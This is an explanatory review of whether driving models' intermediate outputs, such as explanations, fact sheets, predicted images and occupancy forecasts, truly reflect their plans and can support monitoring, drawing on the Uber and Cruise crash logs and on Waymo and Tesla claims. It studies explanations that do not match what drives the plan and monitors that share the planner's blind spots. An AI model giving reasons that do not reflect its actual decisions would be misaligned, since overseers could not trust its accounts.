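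Winter and colleagues also edited the explanations, using a mode in which GridDriver writes them before the plan. The table shows the average change in the length of a three-second path for the version that also received the vehicle's speed and other motion data.

| Inserted text | Situation | Change in path length |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian warning | Pedestrian present | −0.46 m |
| Pedestrian warning | No pedestrian | −0.49 m |
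| "Road ahead is free" | Road free | +0.64 m |
| "Road ahead is free" | Road blocked | +0.55 m |

The plan changed with the meaning of the text but hardly depended on whether the text was true, although the model had the BEV grid as input. Generic text also lengthened the plans of a stopped vehicle by 0.96 metres. The researchers suggest that GridDriver had learned to associate explanatory sentences with starting to move.

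On the research vehicle, GridDriver writes its explanation after the plan, so the explanation a passenger reads can't have affected that plan, and the editing results don't apply to that explanation. The icons are more closely related to the plan because both come from the same internal vector, but an icon and a path can still depend on different information in that vector.

A simple probe explained 37% of the variation in vehicle occupancy from the patches that enter the language model, but only 8% from the vector that produces the plan. For drivable area, the figures were 62% and 30%. The drop may occur because the plan needs information about only a few vehicles, or because the vector stores positions in a form the probe can't read. Either way, a clear BEV grid at the input doesn't show that the planner retained the information an overseer can see in it.

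### Written facts with distances

A language model can also write measurements. In *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026), a fine-tuned model takes images from three front cameras and writes a fact sheet. The sheet gives the free width on each side of the route, the adjacent lanes and their direction, the traffic light and the distance to its stop line, the gap to the vehicle ahead, and the positions and speeds of other road users. It also gives the distance to the first point where the vehicle has to stop.

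A separate planner called Drive-JEPA proposes 32 paths. Five rules then reject any path on which the vehicle would

- extend more than half a metre beyond the stated free width,
- come within half a metre of a stated road user, assuming that road user keeps its speed and direction,
- drive in an oncoming lane,
- pass the stop line at a red light, or
- go more than three metres beyond the stated stopping point.

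The system follows the remaining path that the planner ranks highest, or the planner's original choice if no paths remain. An auditor can see which fact and which rule caused each change, much as an auditor of P3 can see how occupancy affected a path's cost.

The facts the model stated were fairly accurate before the system's final round of training. On real scenes, the stated stopping distance was within two metres of the true distance 72% of the time. But when there was a stop ahead, the model reported a clear road in 20% of cases, and it missed about a third of red lights.

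On a difficult set of NAVSIM scenes, the rules raised the planner's score from 41.2 to 43.6. To test whether the facts caused the gain, Jain and colleagues ran two controls. One applied the rules to facts from a different scene and scored 3.5 points lower than with the right facts. The other, the matched control, switched to the next-best path in the same frames without using any facts. Using the facts scored 2.0 points higher than this control, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.1 to 4.2. The gain may therefore have come from changing the path in frames where the planner's first choice was poor.

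The rules changed the path in 1,221 frames. In only 40% of these frames, the rejected path also failed the simulator's own version of the test. In the other 60%, the simulator's test did not support the reason for the change, but the auditor still has a precise record of that reason. An engineer can therefore find and correct it, which is harder when the change happens inside a network.

The researchers also gave the same facts to two learned components, one that reranked the planner's paths and a retrained version of the planner's final stage.

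| Use of the facts | Score without facts | Score with facts |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 41.2 | 43.6 |
| Five rules, with exact facts from the simulator | 41.2 | 45.6 |
| Learned reranker | 36.7 | 35.5 |
| Retrained planner stage | 40.8 | 39.4 |

Neither learned component benefited from the facts, though the drops in score were within the range of chance. The reranker used the facts, since removing them changed its choice in more than a third of frames, but the path it chose complied with the fact sheet only about half the time. Both components scored below the original planner even without the facts, so a better design might make more use of the facts.

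With exact facts, the rules scored 3.6 points above their matched control, a margin clearly above zero, so accurate facts can help. But when further training improved the written facts on average, the rules' gain fell to 1.2 points. Perhaps the corrected facts weren't the ones that mattered for these paths.

A later version of the system used only the stopping-distance rule, on top of an improved planner. On a large set of mostly ordinary scenes, it gained 3.7 points in the 344 scenes where the original planner failed and lost 2.1 points in the others. In those 344 scenes, facts from other frames worked about as well as facts from the correct frame, so the gain there may have come from stopping earlier, regardless of the reason for stopping.

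Like an object list, a fact sheet leaves out anything its designers did not include a category for. If the delivery van's ramp fits none of the categories, no rule can reject a path that runs into it.

### Predicting an image before planning

Zeng, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *FutureSightDrive*, argue that text loses too much spatial detail and that a driving model should reason in pictures. Their model first uses the current camera images and the navigation command to predict an image of the road ahead, which is its visual chain of thought. It draws future lane dividers in red and three-dimensional boxes around road users on this image. It then plans a path from the current images and the predicted one.

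The model builds the picture from a vocabulary of small image pieces, choosing one after another as a language model chooses words. To save time, it predicts only the front view, at 128 by 192 pixels.

In open-loop tests on nuScenes, the average collision rate was 0.58% with no chain of thought, 0.53% with text, 0.50% with a mixture of text and images, and 0.40% with the annotated image. The distance from the human path barely changed, from 0.98 metres without a chain of thought to 0.96 with the image. The largest difference in collisions is roughly ten frames in a test set of a few thousand.

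Some of FutureSightDrive's improvement came from training. Pretraining the model to answer questions about scenes and predict images reduced the collision rate from 0.67% to 0.58%, even when the model produced no image before planning. The rate fell further, to 0.40%, when the model produced an image first, which is better evidence that the image itself helps. However, that version had also learned from future lanes and boxes while learning to plan, so training could still account for part of the drop.

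A small demonstration comes closest to testing whether the planned path depends on the predicted image. The researchers gave the model the right navigation command when it predicted the image, then a wrong one when it planned the path. In the examples they show, the path still followed the road, but without the predicted image it went badly off course. The image apparently carried enough information to outweigh the wrong command. A proper test would replace the image with one in which the cyclist swings out, or with one from another street, and measure the change in the path over many scenes. No published study seems to have done this for FutureSightDrive. Nguyen and colleagues list visual chain of thought among the designs their results don't cover.

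### From pixels back to metres

An overseer who wants to check a path against a predicted image has to find the road users in the image, estimate how far away they are, and place them on the same map as the path. The image contains none of these distances. For a simple camera,

height in image = f · (true height) / (distance)

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose the image is 192 pixels wide and covers an angle of 70 degrees, which makes f about 137. A cyclist 1.8 metres tall and 30 metres away is then 8.2 pixels high. At 34 metres, the cyclist is 7.3 pixels high. An error of one pixel thus moves the cyclist by about four metres, which is most of a car's length. A child 1.5 metres tall at 25 metres has the same height in the image as the adult at 30.

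Errors in speed are even larger. To find a speed, the overseer has to compare positions at two moments. If the images are half a second apart, an error of 4 metres in one position becomes an error of 8 metres per second, which could make a stationary cyclist seem to ride away at nearly 30 km/h.

The point where a road user's feet or tyres touch the road gives a better estimate of distance if the road is flat, and the boxes that FutureSightDrive draws can also help. In practice, though, the check needs another model to recover depth and motion, and that model was probably trained on real photographs. If it puts a cyclist in the wrong place, the overseer has to work out whether the error came from the predicted image or from the model that measured it. A check on an occupancy grid can start from positions in metres.

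The overseer also needs to know where the camera will be, because the predicted image shows the street from the ego vehicle's future position. FutureSightDrive produces the image before the path, so the viewpoint reflects an expected movement that the model does not output. If the final path is slower than that movement, the image and the path describe different futures. *Learning Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a model that proposes an action, predicts the image that would follow and then corrects the path. The viewpoint is easier to determine because the model outputs the action first, but the image is a forecast for that action and not for the corrected path.

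Image-quality scores don't show whether a predicted image is correct. Zeng and colleagues report a Fréchet Inception Distance of 10.1, which is better than the scores of several specialised image generators. This score compares the overall statistics of generated images with those of real ones, so a set in which every cyclist looked natural but rode on the wrong side of a van could still score well. A forecast image also shows only one future, while an occupancy grid can show several.

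### Latent reasoning

Producing text or images takes time, so some designers keep the reasoning in internal vectors. *Think Densely, Act Sparsely* (2026) presents LECDrive, a VLA model with 24 extra vectors for each camera view. During training, eight learn to reproduce general image features, eight learn to divide the scene into classes such as vehicles, pedestrians and road markings, and eight learn the distance to each visible surface. Three large vision models supply the training targets, without human labels.

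This training raised LECDrive's planning score on NAVSIM from 88.49 to 89.81 with its final method of choosing paths, and from 86.04 to 89.15 with a simpler one. These gains don't show how much any particular plan depends on the extra vectors.

Engineers remove the three vision models before the vehicle drives, along with the small decoders that turn the vectors into readable maps of classes and distances. Planning time rises only from 0.80 to 0.85 seconds, but the vehicle has nothing readable to display or log. The designers call LECDrive interpretable, which is true if an engineer keeps the decoders and runs them on saved vectors. The decoded maps would show the present scene from the cameras' viewpoint, with no forecast, and their accuracy would depend on the models that supplied the training targets.

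This resembles OccVLA, where engineers can skip the occupancy grid after training, but LECDrive still uses its vectors, along with other inputs, to produce the path. An engineer could change the vectors and see whether the plan changes accordingly. *TrajWAM* (2026) trains a VLA model to predict features of the future bird's-eye view for a given path. Its readout of those features also runs only during training.

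### People as readers

No published study appears to compare how well people judge planners from bird's-eye-view displays, written explanations and predicted images. The available evidence comes from researchers who labeled examples for other purposes.

Yu and colleagues' annotators had the explanation, the path drawn from above, the path's coordinates and the full video. A second annotator independently labelled ten of the 150 pairs. The two agreed on nine of the ten reliability labels and all the consistency and safety labels. On a separate set of pairs from hazardous scenes, they agreed on 13 of 19 reliability labels, 14 of 18 consistency labels and 17 of 18 safety labels. People with all this material can apparently judge the plans fairly consistently, but less so in hazardous scenes. The study doesn't show how well they would have done with only the view from above, or whether that view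 helped.

In *MoRAL* (Govindarajulu Kaliamurthi and Liu, 2026), a person needed 10 to 20 minutes to review a small model's written answers to eight questions about a single frame. The questions are about a picture of the scene from above, drawn from lidar and radar data, in which colours show distance and wedges show how fast something is approaching. The reviewer had to compare this picture with six camera views and the list of detected objects. Reviewing all 2,304 test records would have taken hundreds of hours, so the researchers reviewed 40 frames by hand and used an AI judge for the rest.

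In that small sample, people rated the trained model 3.18 out of 5 and an untrained model given six camera images 1.70. The trained model's answers may have been clear enough to score, but clear answers are little help when they miss an emergency, and the model recognised only 77 of 161 cases that called for emergency braking.

Passengers have different needs from engineers. During test drives, Winter and colleagues found that frequent explanations and too many icons overwhelmed the passenger. They reduced the display to simple icons and kept each sentence on screen for at least two seconds. At 10 metres per second, a vehicle travels 20 metres in two seconds. Such a display may help a passenger understand a manoeuvre, but it is poorly suited to catching a bad plan before the vehicle carries it out.

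### What each trace can show

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 130 methods in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*. They conclude that text is the easiest trace to read but the weakest on distances, and that latent reasoning is closer to the controls but harder to verify. They ran no experiments of their own. The table compares the systems discussed here in a similar way.

| Trace | What a check can measure | What it tends to leave out | Who can read it |
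|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | Whether the named things are there; whether the path carries out the manoeuvre, given a map | Distances, exact timing, road users it doesn't mention | Almost anyone |
| Written fact sheet | Errors in metres and broken rules | Anything without an entry | Engineers, and others with some help |
| Predicted camera image | Likeness to the later image; positions only with a further model | Distances, speeds, alternative futures, areas out of view | Almost anyone, for a general impression |
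| Latent reasoning | What a probe or saved decoder can extract | Any readable record while driving | Engineers with access to the model |
| Occupancy forecasts and motion predictions | Errors and overlaps in metres and seconds; calibration of probabilities | Signals, right of way, reasons | Engineers; others may need practice |

Occupancy forecasts omit information that matters in ordinary traffic. Suppose the ego vehicle waits behind the delivery van while the oncoming car passes. The forecast shows where the car will be, but not that it has priority. If the oncoming driver flashes the headlights to let the ego vehicle go first, a standard grid doesn't record that either. It also doesn't show whether a traffic light is red, so GridDriver had to add a separate traffic-light detector to its BEV features.

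A written explanation can mention the priority rule, the flashed headlights and the red light. An overseer can then compare the stated reason with the video and the traffic rules. The text may be wrong, though. When Nguyen and colleagues tested ORION close to red lights, it gave the wrong colour in nearly half of the explanations that mentioned the light. Like a forecast, a stated reason also doesn't show for certain what the planner was aiming for.

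Tang and colleagues suggest that future systems may need a compact internal representation for control and a faithful external trace for monitoring. Engineers could build a more modest combination now by extending the lane-aware monitor. They could take the intended manoeuvre from the explanation, the lane from a map, and the missing distances to other road users from an object list. They could then check each claim in the explanation against something measurable.

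Nobody seems to have tested a text monitor against a good occupancy monitor on the same plans. Yu and colleagues did test a simple distance rule, which raises an alarm if any road user is inside the area the ego vehicle could reach within two seconds. It caught four of the nine unsafe paths and raised 33 false alarms, while the best text monitor caught seven and raised 18 false alarms. But the distance rule ignores the planned path, so it can't distinguish a plan that brakes for a cyclist from one that doesn't. Yu and colleagues could not properly run stronger monitors such as Argus because their simulator doesn't provide all the information those monitors need.

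## Records from vehicles on public roads

Most of the evidence on whether intermediate outputs help an overseer comes from simulators and recorded drives. Two crashes on public roads also provide evidence. In both cases, engineers could read how the automated vehicle had classified the pedestrian in the seconds before it hit her, and where it had expected her to go.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's human operator was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its final report, HAR-19/03, from data Uber supplied.

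| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Drove on at 44 mph (71 km/h) |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | Drove on |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Drove on |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | Drove on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown | Switched between stationary and the next lane | Planned to slow for a right turn at the next junction |
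| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Drove on |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left | Drove on |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the Volvo's lane | Planned to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane | Could no longer steer around her; held back its brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |

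The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

The main failure in this log was a false prediction. The system reported no sensor faults, and it detected the woman when the Volvo was still more than 100 metres away. But it never classified her as a pedestrian, and until the last second and a half it predicted that she would stay out of the Volvo's lane. The plan was consistent with those predictions and apparently depended on them, because the system planned a path around her when it predicted that she would be partly in the lane.

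The Volvo had begun to slow slightly by 1.5 seconds before impact, and its logged plans show that it was slowing for the turn. Without those plans, the change in speed could look like a late reaction to the woman.

### What the log left unexplained

In the log, the predicted path returned to "stationary" almost every time the classification changed. The explanation came from the software's design, though an investigator might have guessed it from the pattern. Whenever the system changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path and relied instead on a typical goal for the new class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Objects classified as unknown had no goal, so the system treated them as stationary.

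The system could predict that someone would cross the road outside a crosswalk only if it had continuously classified that person as a pedestrian. The woman was moving across the road the whole time, but the system repeatedly discarded the evidence of her movement.

The delay before braking is even harder to explain from the log. The prediction was right by 1.2 seconds before impact, but the system did not brake for the pedestrian then. Uber had programmed a one-second wait, called action suppression, for any emergency that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a change in deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The wait gave the system time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, although no alarm alerted her when it began. Uber said it feared that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. An investigator with only the log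 might suspect slow computation or faulty brakes instead.

After the wait, the system would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within those limits, not just to make the impact less severe. Under the second limit, 5 metres per second cubed, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 metres per second squared, and only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that braking at once within that limit would have reduced the impact speed from 39 to about 30 mph. With the limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have been about 22 mph, but a forecast of the woman's position does not include any of these figures.

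Uber later removed the wait and made its prediction system keep an object's earlier positions when the object's class changed. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software. The company reported that the software classified the woman as a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The new version also contained other changes, so this result doesn't show how much each one contributed.

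### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed a heavily redacted copy of Exponent's review with the California Public Utilities Commission. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) used the review and the legal report filed with it to reconstruct a fuller timeline.

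The predictions were better in this case. At 7.7 seconds before the taxi hit the woman, the system predicted that she would cross the taxi's lane. It also predicted that she would be gone by the time the taxi arrived, and the taxi kept accelerating. She left the lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. At 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit her, the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision.

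The taxi did not respond to the possible collision between the Nissan and the pedestrian because it compared each predicted path only with its own plan. Exponent found that the system did not account for the possibility that the two might hit each other. A check for overlap between the taxi's plan and either predicted path would have found none. The two paths in the log show that a collision was possible, but explaining why the taxi drove on required knowing how the planner used them.

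The Nissan struck the woman 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, and the taxi's cameras had her in view. About a second later the system lost track of her, and it recognised her only intermittently after that. She landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the taxi hit her. The on-board collision checker predicted an impact at 0.41 seconds before contact, and the taxi sent braking and steering commands at 0.25 seconds. Koopman notes that it sent them because it detected "occupied space" ahead, without reliably classifying what filled it. This is slight real-world support for occupancy over object lists, since the system still registered the space as occupied when the woman was missing from the object list. The commands came too late to prevent the impact, which occurred at 18.6 mph (30 km/h).

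Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the taxi could have stopped in time. Exponent calculated that a braking request 0.78 seconds before impact, just as the woman landed, would have avoided contact. But it also concluded that the crash might have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the first collision, which is hard to reconcile with its own calculation. When the Nissan struck her, the taxi was roughly 23 metres from the point of impact and needed about 6.5 metres to stop. Koopman's view that it had time seems better supported, although a system that braked for every possible collision in the next lane would often brake unnecessarily.

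The dragging had a different cause. The system's estimate of the woman's position was wrong at the moment of impact, so it classified the collision as a side impact. It was designed to respond to side impacts by moving the taxi to the edge of the road instead of making an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept the system from registering this, and the taxi set off again within a tenth of a second of stopping. The woman's legs were in the left camera's view throughout, but the system detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. The taxi finally stopped because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others.

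An investigator could find the false side impact and the wrong position in the logs. To explain the movement that followed, Exponent also needed the faulty map and the rules for what to do after each kind of collision. The logs recorded that the system had not consistently recognised the woman as a person, but this did not cause the dragging, because under those rules the system treated every object other than a vehicle like a pedestrian after a collision.

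### What could have used these outputs in time

In both cases, people read the predictions after the crash. The operator in Tempe could not have read them at the time because her tablet showed only the route and the Volvo's movement along it. For most of the last six seconds before the crash, she was also looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an operator who was watching the road would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, even without the predictions.

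An automatic monitor with the right rule could have reacted to the outputs. The overlap checks that researchers have tested would have found little wrong in Tempe until the last second or so, because they assume the planner's predictions are correct. But for more than a second, the system switched between classifying the object ahead as a vehicle and as unknown. A monitor could have treated those changes as a warning, since a cautious driver who couldn't tell what was in the road would slow down. In San Francisco, a rule that compared other road users' paths with one another could have raised an alarm almost five seconds before the taxi hit the woman. Both rules' false-alarm rates are unknown, and on a busy street both might slow the vehicle constantly.

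The Volvo already had a check that did not use Uber's predictions. Its factory-fitted emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system disabled it when driving the car. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with the factory braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been worse.

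In that simulation, the factory system began to brake 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's system recognised the emergency. Most of the benefit would therefore have come from Uber's system braking as soon as it recognised the emergency. Because it waited before acting, better predictions alone would have been of limited use.

### What Waymo says about its vehicles

In 2018, Uber's system passed human-readable object classes and predicted paths to its planner. Companies now describe designs that pass more of this information as learned features. Their descriptions include few of the details a researcher would need to test them.

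Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model whose parts exchange learned features and are trained together. The model also produces structured outputs such as objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout. Waymo says it uses these outputs to validate the system's decisions while driving, to run simulations and to evaluate driving afterwards. One part of the model quickly combines camera, lidar and radar data, and another, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead. The lane beside it may be free, so an occupancy grid would show a clear path, but the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn around.

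According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), an "independent onboard validation layer" that itself uses AI checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks paths that break a limit or risk a collision.

How independent Waymo's validation layer is depends on where it gets its information, and Waymo doesn't say whether the layer detects road users separately. In Waymo's 2025 description, the decoder that proposes paths also produces signals for validating them. If the layer relies on those signals and on the model's own list of objects, it may miss whatever the planner misses. Waymo has not published how often the layer intervenes, how many of its alarms are false or how many hazards it misses. Researchers have measured these rates for monitors such as Argus, so a comparison would be possible if Waymo published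 its own.

A similar doubt applies to the Critic, the program that Waymo uses to find poor driving in its logs. Waymo argues that without the Critic, the driving system would be evaluating its own driving. But according to the company's 2025 account, the driving system, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same underlying model, so they may share some of that model's blind spots.

Waymo has a commercial reason to stress these safeguards. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) pointed out that the standards Waymo wants others to adopt favour a company with its long head start. In the same article, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said that purely end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Waymo's record of more than 200 million driverless miles is evidence that its whole system works at scale,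 but it doesn't show how much the structured outputs or the validation layer contribute.

### Tesla and Wayve

In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a talk that a third party transcribed, Elluswamy (2025), who leads Tesla's AI team, said that the company's single network turns camera video into driving actions without an explicit perception stage. Engineers can prompt the same network for three-dimensional occupancy, other objects, traffic lights, road boundaries or an explanation in words. But he said that "the only thing that actually matters in the car is the control actions" and called everything else auxiliary.

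The outputs can still help Tesla's engineers with debugging. Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, explained that engineers can attach geometric outputs, such as the positions and expected movements of other vehicles, during training and detach them when the car drives. If a car parks too close to another, for example, an engineer can use these outputs to check whether the network misjudged the geometry.

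He also suggested that engineers can trace a wrong action back to the step that failed. This works only if the action depends on the output they inspect, but he presented no experiment that edits an occupancy output and measures the change in the car's actions. As with PARA-Drive's displays, an accurate reconstruction of the parked car would not show that the planner had used that reconstruction.

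In a June 2026 talk with the same title, Elluswamy said that each Tesla car has two computers with separate power supplies and a copy of the networks on each, and that the two check each other. This protects against a computer failure, but probably not against an obstacle that both copies miss because of their training. He mentioned explicit collision checks only when answering a question about rewards and penalties in Tesla's simulator. The cars may also use such checks, but he did not say that they do.

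Less is public about Wayve, a British company that also trains a single large driving model. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* mentions a Wayve diagram that includes a "safety expert sub-system", but the publication found no explanation of what it does. The article argues that companies exaggerate their differences, since Waymo's model is also trained as a whole and its competitors may have more separate parts than they advertise.

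### Three views of the same street

The picture of the street shown to passengers can differ from the one engineers see and the one the planner uses. Tesla's screen has given passengers the most detailed view. InsideEVs reported that version 9 of Tesla's driver-assistance software, a test release that predates the end-to-end system, showed occupants a live drawing of what the vehicle had detected. When that drawing later developed faults, Teslarati reported that, according to a software-tracking service, they had no effect on driving. This is weak evidence about Tesla's software, but it illustrates a common problem. If a cyclist vanishes from the screen, a passenger can't tell whether the cyclist is also missing from the planner's data or only from the drawing.

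Engineers see much more. According to Understanding AI, those at Waymo can compare the list of objects with what was really in a scene, which lets them test that part of the system separately. But the planner probably receives more than the list. The article suggests that each object is likely to reach it as a learned vector, which for a pedestrian might include the position of the head and arms. If so, an engineer who finds a correct box around a pedestrian has confirmed only part of what the planner received.

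Uber's older design gave engineers a more direct view of the information the planner used. The log recorded the classes and predicted paths that the planner acted on, which is a large part of why the NTSB could explain the crash so precisely.

### Who keeps the record

The NTSB could check only part of Uber's log independently. The Volvo's factory-fitted recorders stored 8 to 15 seconds of data around the crash, and the investigators used this data to confirm the vehicle's speed and motion. For the classifications and predictions, they relied on Uber's data and on a playback the company prepared at their request.

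Three general rules on vehicle recorders did not, as first adopted, require companies to keep predicted paths or occupancy forecasts, though later amendments and newer rules may go further. The US federal rule on event data recorders covers data such as speed, braking and airbags. California's 2012 law on autonomous vehicles requires them to store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane-keeping systems, requires a record of events such as system activation and requests for the driver to take over. The NTSB's six recommendations after the Tempe crash covered safety assessments, test permits and safety management, not recording.

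The Tempe investigation shows that officials can make good use of intermediate outputs when a company hands them over. In San Francisco, the detailed analysis came from Exponent, a consultancy that Cruise had hired, and the early dispute with regulators was about video. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the crash, saying that the company had not disclosed the dragging and that the department had learned of it from another agency. Cruise's staff said they had tried to show the full video. The public version of Exponent's review leaves out some details, such as which way the system estimated the woman was moving when the Nissan hit her. The public documents on these two crashes don't show how far official investigators have used such outputs in more recent cases.

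A rule requiring companies to preserve sensor data could still help with end-to-end systems. If a company keeps the camera video, its engineers can rerun the network on it after a crash and generate the occupancy output that nobody recorded at the time. An outside investigator could do this only with the company's cooperation.
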